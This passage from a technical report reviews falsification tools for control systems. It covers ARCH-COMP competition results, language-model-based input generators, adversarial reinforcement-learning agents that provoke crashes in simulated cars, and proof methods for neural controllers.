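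The results of one other entry, Part-X, are inconsistent with this. Part-X is a second algorithm within Ψ-TaLiRo that estimates what share of all inputs violates a requirement. For AFC27, it estimated between 59 and 73 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If that were right, random testing would usually find a violation on its first or second try. The independent check confirmed none of Part-X's ten counterexamples to AFC27, so either Part-X's set-up differed from that of the other entries or the estimate is badly wrong. Khandait and colleagues say they do not analyse these figures in depth.

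The tools' results differed more sharply on AFC33. Random testing, ARIsTEO, ATheNA and Ψ-TaLiRo failed in every trial. FlexiFal succeeded in all ten, averaging 170 simulations. One other tool, apparently ForeSee, also succeeded in all ten and needed only one simulation each time, while GLLMPro appears to have no result. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) reported the same split and the same simulation counts a year earlier in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*. Finding a violation on the first simulation in all ten trials must result from how the tool picks its starting inputs, because robustness can guide the search only after the first simulation.

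### Why the simulation counts are hard to compare

The count includes only the simulations in the final trials. It leaves out considerable earlier work on some tools, such as the runs FlexiFal's developers use to look, by trial and error, for the smallest initial data set that still leads to success. Choosing the size this way probably explains why FlexiFal's average and median on AFC33 are both exactly 170.

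ATheNA's developers go further and reverse-engineer each model to write their hand-made score. For AFC27, that score makes up 80 percent of what the search minimizes. It steers the search towards inputs in which the lowest throttle value has neighbours above 40 degrees, and then pushes the lowest value down. This nearly describes how to produce the jump in the formula. But the score is hard to call an unfair advantage, because ATheNA was the slowest tool on AFC27 and the only one to fail in a trial.

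Ψ-TaLiRo's median of 101 simulations on AFC27 has a different cause. Its search tries 100 sampled inputs before using its statistical model to choose more, so it usually succeeded with the first input chosen using the model. It might have looked much faster with a smaller initial sample. It also had to share one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements on a benchmark model. Its 2026 figures are those of 2025 because the team submitted nothing new.

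Ten trials are also too few to give a stable average. ARIsTEO's average on AFC27 was 231 simulations in 2025 and 5.9 in 2026, though the settings were described as the same. The median only fell from 5 to 4, so a few slow trials must account for the difference.

The independent check rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs for AFC27 because their throttle angle was recorded as exactly 61.2, which the rules forbid. The real values were slightly lower, but the file format had rounded them up. The organisers concluded that both sides were correct.

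Many entries are also partial. FalCAuN, which learns a finite-state approximation of the model, would need control points at most 0.05 seconds apart to express the "rise" in AFC27, and it doesn't support the fixed input format. The reinforcement-learning tool CRLFal has no AFC results either. Khandait and colleagues declared no winner in 2026, as in 2025, and advise engineers to choose the tool that suits their needs. That seems right for AFC, where ForeSee has the best record, but this may be due to well-placed starting points on one model.

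### Language models as falsifiers

GLLMPro prompts GPT-5 with the requirement, a description of the model's inputs and the robustness of earlier attempts to generate up to eight new inputs at a time. A filter discards malformed, repeated or out-of-range inputs before simulation. On AFC27, GPT-5 has an advantage over a numerical optimizer because it can read in the formula that the throttle must jump between less than 8.8 and more than 40 degrees.

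Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) present a fuller study in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their tool, LLM-Falsifier, prompts a language model for one input per round. The prompt includes the last ten attempts with their robustness, some of the output values and the moment that determined the robustness, such as the time of the highest speed. They tested the tool on 21 of the competition's requirements, in the variant where teams choose the form of the input, which excludes AFC. With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and at most 100 simulations per trial, it matched or beat the best 2025 tool on 14 of the 21. On six, its first input violated the requirement in all ten trials.

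One requirement for the transmission model is that the speed stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. When the prompt contained only numbered inputs and robustness values, the smaller gpt-5-nano needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed once in ten trials. Adding the formula and signal names such as "throttle" and "brake" reduced the average to 1.4, with no failures. In a reasoning record from another model, gpt-oss-20b, the model concluded that full throttle and no braking would violate the requirement. On one requirement for a line of five cars, however, adding names and the formula raised the average from 12 simulations to 59 and cut the successes from ten to five.

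Names cannot fully explain the results, since gpt-5-nano also did well without them in some cases. Given only the number of inputs and their ranges, it violated a requirement on the position of a levitating magnet with its first input in all ten trials. Random testing did not violate the same requirement in any of its ten trials. Language models probably tend to produce round or extreme numbers, which are often good guesses on these benchmarks.

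The language models may be remembering the answers, since the benchmarks are public and the competition reports describe in words which inputs ATheNA's developers aim for. GLLMPro also keeps the original signal names in its prompts. For a rule like "stay below 120", the models hardly need memory, as any driver would think of full throttle. But the experiment with and without names can't distinguish recall from reasoning, because a familiar name could prompt either. A better test would use a system model that has never been published, and neither team reports such a test.

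Both tools have trouble with requirements on gears, where robustness is flat, as local search did in the mining experiments. With gpt-5-mini, LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of two of the four requirements on gear changes. With gpt-oss-20b, it found a violation of one of those two in a single trial out of ten. GLLMPro, using a fixed input format, found violations of both in every trial but needed more simulations than random testing, 36.4 against 20.5 for one requirement and 161 against 47.9 for the other.

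Speed is another drawback. On the transmission model, each round with gpt-5-mini took 82 seconds on average, which is far too long if a simulation takes a second or two. But a model like Toyota's prototype air controller needs about four minutes to simulate 50 seconds of driving, so avoiding even a few simulations would make up for the wait.

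## Testing systems with learned components

Engineers increasingly train neural networks to do part of a control system's work instead of coding it by hand. In their book chapter, Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan call verifying such systems a challenge problem. People cannot understand how a network arrives at its output, and networks have made well-publicized mistakes that could endanger lives. Proof tools have had more success with networks that act as controllers, because these are usually small. Perception networks, which interpret camera images or laser scans, are much larger, and their correct behavior is hard to specify. Falsification handles their size better because it only has to run them. But Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe the number of simulations, and the time each one takes, as "astronomically high".

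### What changes for falsification

A simulator can run a closed loop that contains a neural network, and the robustness of the requirement "the car keeps a safe distance" depends only on how the cars move. So if the network is a controller that takes a few numbers as input, the search works as before.

A camera makes the inputs harder to describe. A throttle signal with ten control points is ten numbers, but a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is 921,600, and almost all combinations of those numbers give noise that no camera would record. Testers therefore let the search vary a short description of the scene, such as the position of another car, and use a game engine or robot simulator to draw the image. The search can then find only failures in scenes that the description can cover, and a network that fails on a drawn scene might handle the real one correctly.

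Writing the requirement is also difficult, because STL compares signals with numbers, and no inequality over pixel values expresses "the camera sees correctly". To judge a network's answer, a tester has to know what the image shows, and Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, note that such labels are expensive and take a lot of work. A simulation can supply them automatically, because the program that draws a pedestrian also sets its position. An engineer can also avoid needing labels by writing the requirement for the whole car, such as "never hit anything", so that a misread image matters only if it leads to a crash.

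Tommaso Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia used this approach in *Compositional falsification of cyber-physical systems with machine learning components* (2017), a paper Deshmukh did not work on. They first simulate the car twice without images, once as if its perception network were always right and once as if it were always wrong. Where the car is safe in one case and crashes in the other, its safety depends on the network, so they search only those situations for images that the network misreads. This avoids many computationally intensive runs.

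Another way to save runs is to search a substitute for the system that takes less computation to run, as ARIsTEO does. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a method that fits a neural network to the system's motion, turns the network into explicit equations and uses them to compute promising inputs. On ARCH-COMP benchmarks from 2024, the method needed orders of magnitude fewer runs of the system than optimizers that don't model its motion.

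### Training another driver to cause a crash

Other drivers also react to a self-driving car, and a fixed input signal can't reproduce their reactions. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) replace the signal with an adversary, a simulated road user trained to make the tested car violate its requirement. Xin Qin and Deshmukh were at the University of Southern California, and Nikos Aréchiga and Andrew Best at the Toyota Research Institute. Only the adversary is learned, and all the tested cars have hand-written controllers. The method only needs to simulate the car, so it would work the same way on one with a learned controller, but the paper includes no such test.

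In their toy example, an adversary chases the tested agent on a grid, and the agent must avoid being caught within a set number of steps. An ordinary falsification tool might find that the adversary wins by moving up three times and left twice, which traps the agent in a corner. The same five moves may fail from a different starting position. A policy gives an action for every situation, so the adversary can change course when the agent does.

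Training works as follows:

1. The engineer writes the tested car's requirement in temporal logic, along with rules for the adversary, ranked by importance.
2. The simulator runs both road users together. At each step the adversary observes the situation, such as the distance and the two speeds, and chooses an action.
3. At the end of the run, the program computes a single reward from the recorded behaviour.
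4. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy, favouring actions that led to high rewards, and the next run begins.

Without the rules, the adversary would cause uninteresting failures, for instance by reversing down a motorway into the car behind. If the adversary obeys every rule, its reward is the negated robustness of the tested car's requirement, so a bad violation earns a high reward. Qin and colleagues limit robustness to a fixed range, for example from −10 to 10. With that range, an adversary that breaks a rule receives −10 times the number of rules ranked at or below the most important one it broke. If there are three rules, breaking only the least important gives −10 and breaking the most important gives −30. An adversary that obeys every rule never scores below −10, so breaking a rule never earns more than obeying them all.

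Mark Koren, Mykel Kochenderfer and others had already trained adversaries with reinforcement learning in their work on adaptive stress testing. They designed the rewards by hand, whereas Qin and colleagues derive them from the formulas.

### When an adversary can be reused

Qin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the adversary can be reused without retraining to test the car from a new starting position or to test a modified car.

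Reinforcement learning estimates a value for each state, which is the future reward from that state, multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Since the only reward comes at the last step, T, the value of a starting state is γᵀ times the final reward. Suppose that the adversary has learned the best possible policy and forces a violation by a margin τ from one starting state. If another starting state has a value within a small δ of the first, the adversary will also obey its rules from there, and the margin will be at least

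τ − δ/γᵀ

The requirement fails again as long as this is positive. With γ = 0.99, 100 steps, a margin of 2 and a difference in value of 0.1, the new margin is at least 2 − 0.1/0.366, or about 1.7.

If training stops early and every learned value is within α of the best possible one, the bound becomes τ − (2α + β)/γᵀ, where β is the difference between the two learned values. This bound is of limited use, because a tester with an accurate value can already tell from it whether the adversary will succeed. Learning accurate values for starting states the adversary hasn't tried is the hard part. Q-learning, which keeps a table with an entry for every state and action, eventually learns accurate values if it keeps trying every action in every state. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this method may never converge.

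For a modified car, the theorem assumes that the old and new systems can always match each other's moves while staying within a distance ε. If the old car violated the requirement by a margin greater than ε, the new car must violate it too. For example, if the old car failed by two metres and the new one always stays within one metre of where the old one would have been, the new car also fails. The theorem also guarantees that the adversary will keep to its rules. This seems to need a further condition that the theorem doesn't state, because an adversary that only just obeyed a rule could break it after a shift of ε.

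### What the experiments found

Qin and colleagues trained an adversary on a 4 × 4 grid map against an agent that moved two cells per step. They then changed the map or the agent's speed and counted the starting positions from which the adversary won.

| Test | Trained adversary | Random adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 map, as in training | 163 of 240 (68%) | 7 of 240 (3%) |
| 5 × 5 map | 422 of 600 (70%) | 6 of 600 (1%) |
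| 10 × 10 map | 917 of 9,900 (9%) | 33 of 9,900 (0.3%) |
| 4 × 4 map, agent moves four cells per step | 174 of 240 (72.5%) | 7 of 240 (3%) |

The policy carried over well to the slightly larger map and the faster agent. On the 10 × 10 map it still did far better than chance, but it failed from nine out of ten starting positions, so a tester who relied on it there would miss most violations.

Two further experiments used adversaries trained on a 10 × 10 map. To test the theorem about starting positions, Qin and colleagues took positions from which the adversary won and looked up others with similar learned values. The adversary also won from 97 percent of these when the values differed by less than 1, and from all of them when the difference was less than 0.01. To test the theorem about modified systems, they divided each cell into smaller ones and let the tested agent use the finer grid,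 while the adversary kept its coarse policy. The adversary won from 89 percent of random starting positions when each cell became a 3 × 3 block, and from 78 percent with 5 × 5 blocks.

The driving experiments ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator:

- **Cruise control.** The adversary drives in front and picks one of three accelerations at each step, keeping between a minimum speed and the speed limit. The tested car must keep at least 4.7 metres between the two front bumpers. As a car is 4.54 metres long, that leaves a gap of 16 centimetres.
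- **Lane change.** The adversary merges into the tested car's lane. It must be a safe distance ahead when it does so, since otherwise it could always cause a crash by swerving sideways.
- **Yellow light.** The tested car follows the adversary towards a light that turns red after two seconds. The adversary may not speed or run the red light. It learned to clear the junction on yellow and draw the other car in behind it, which braked too late and was still in the junction on red.

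| Scenario | Training | Runs that ended in a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, deep Q-learning | 1.93 hours | 54.8% |
| Cruise control, Q-learning with a table | 4.83 hours | 55.8% |
| Lane change | 106 runs, 2.53 hours | 71% |
| Lane change | 371 runs, 9.44 hours | 75.8% |
| Yellow light | 162 runs, 1.88 hours | about 60% |
| Yellow light | 247 runs, 2.59 hours | 64% |

These violations are real counterexamples for the simulated cars. The training's contribution is less clear, because the driving experiments have no random adversary for comparison. In the lane-change scenario, 71 percent of the first 106 runs already ended in a collision, and almost four times as much training raised that share by less than five percentage points. Perhaps collisions were easy to cause in that scenario.

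Qin and colleagues also say their adversaries are better than traditional falsification because the adversaries generalize, but they don't run a falsification tool on any of these problems. An engineer who wants one counterexample may well find it sooner with an ordinary search. Training an adversary is worthwhile if the engineer keeps changing the car and can test each version with the same adversary, but the driving experiments only try new starting positions. In the cruise-control scenario, some failing positions had failing neighbours with similar values and others had none. Qin and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training.

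### Judging perception and proving controllers safe

Deshmukh has also worked on how to specify what a perception network should do. With Adel Dokhanchi, Heni Ben Amor and Fainekos, he proposed a quality temporal logic in 2018. Its formulas describe the objects the network detects in each video frame rather than pixels. For example, an engineer can require that if the network detects a cyclist with high confidence, it must keep detecting one for the next few frames. Checking recorded output against such a formula can reveal violations without labelled images. The check gives no guarantee about other videos, and a network that misclassifies the cyclist as a tree in every frame would pass.

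For neural controllers, some of his joint work gives proofs. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe one for a controller trained by reinforcement learning, from a 2018 paper by Cumhur Erkan Tuncali, Kapinski, Hisahiro Ito and Deshmukh. It uses a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state with three properties:

- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- B is positive in every dangerous state.
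- Wherever B is exactly zero, the system's motion makes it decrease.

A run would have to cross from negative to positive values of B to reach an unsafe state, and the last property makes that impossible. A candidate for B comes from simulations, and dReal, an automated solver for nonlinear formulas, then checks the three properties for every relevant state, not just the simulated ones.

A barrier certificate shows that a system never enters a dangerous state, but many STL requirements also involve deadlines and sequences. Navid Hashemi, Bardh Hoxha, Tomoya Yamaguchi, Danil Prokhorov, Fainekos and Deshmukh addressed these in a 2023 paper on a "neurosymbolic" approach, which turns the formula itself into a neural network. This is possible because robustness over a finite number of time steps uses only minimum and maximum operations, and

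min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b)

The function max(0, z), known as ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks. If the controller and the plant model are ReLU networks, they can be combined with the robustness calculation into one large network that takes a starting state and outputs the robustness. A proof tool can then try to show that the output is positive for every permitted starting state. The guarantee applies to the model, so its relevance to the physical plant depends on how accurately the network represents that plant.

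### A magnet and a steam condenser at ARCH-COMP

The 2026 competition included two models with neural controllers, neither of which is Deshmukh's. One is a MathWorks example in which a neural network holds a magnet at a reference height above an electromagnet. If the magnet is too far from that height, it must come within a small tolerance of it inside two seconds and stay there for one second. In the variant with a fixed input format, the reference height takes three values between 1 and 3.

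Five of the eight tools have results for this variant, and Khandait and colleagues report that all five found a violation in all ten trials, with averages between 53 and 158 simulations. The independent check did not confirm the results of ARIsTEO and ATheNA. Random testing also succeeded every time, with an average of 277 simulations, so the requirement is not hard to violate. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) report a result in *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* that may help explain why. Breach, which began by trying only the extreme values of the input, found a violation on its sixth simulation in all 50 trials.

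In the other model, a recurrent neural network (one with internal memory) controls a steam condenser. The steam flow may vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. No tool that reported results in 2026 found a violation of this requirement, either with its own choice of input format or with the fixed format of 20 constant segments. The model has been difficult for years. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) left it out of its experiments because at most one tool in the 2023 competition had falsified it.

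Yet Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), who introduced the model in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, published counterexamples to the same requirement with the same input range. Their method simulates the model on an input and finds the moment when the pressure comes closest to leaving its band. It then uses linear approximations of the model, which Simulink can supply, to work backwards from that moment and calculate how a small change to the input at each earlier time would affect the pressure. It changes the whole input signal accordingly and repeats.

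| Search method | Runs with a violation | Average simulations | Average lowest robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.0843 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.0503 |
| Random sampling with the gradient method | 50 of 50 | 87 | −0.0018 |
| Simulated annealing with the gradient method | 50 of 50 | 62 | −0.0016 |

The pressure leaves a band 0.5 wide by less than 0.002, which helps explain why black-box tools miss the violations. The gradient method also failed on its own when started from three constant inputs, stopping each time at a robustness of about 0.0003 or less, so it needed the random search to supply better starting points.

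The tools' failure to find a violation in 2026 therefore does not show that the controller is safe. Further evidence for free-form inputs comes from 2020, when Ernst and colleagues reported that a tool called zlscheck found a violation of the requirement in all 50 trials. Zlscheck also uses gradients, and its team confirmed the counterexamples on the Simulink model.

Whether the requirement can be violated in the fixed format is less certain, because a counterexample to the free-form version may need an input that 20 constant segments cannot reproduce. ARIsTEO reportedly also found a violation in the fixed format in 2020, on its first simulation in all 50 trials, but no tool repeated the result in 2026. The 2020 result predates the independent check, which uncovered configuration errors and other discrepancies in its first year, according to *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (2021).

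Part-X, the algorithm that estimates what share of inputs violates a requirement, does not settle the matter. Its upper bound for the steam condenser was zero with free-form inputs and 0.0027 percent with the fixed format. But it also gave an upper bound of zero for a requirement on a line of five cars, even though it had found violations of that requirement in nine of ten trials with free-form inputs and in all ten with the fixed format.
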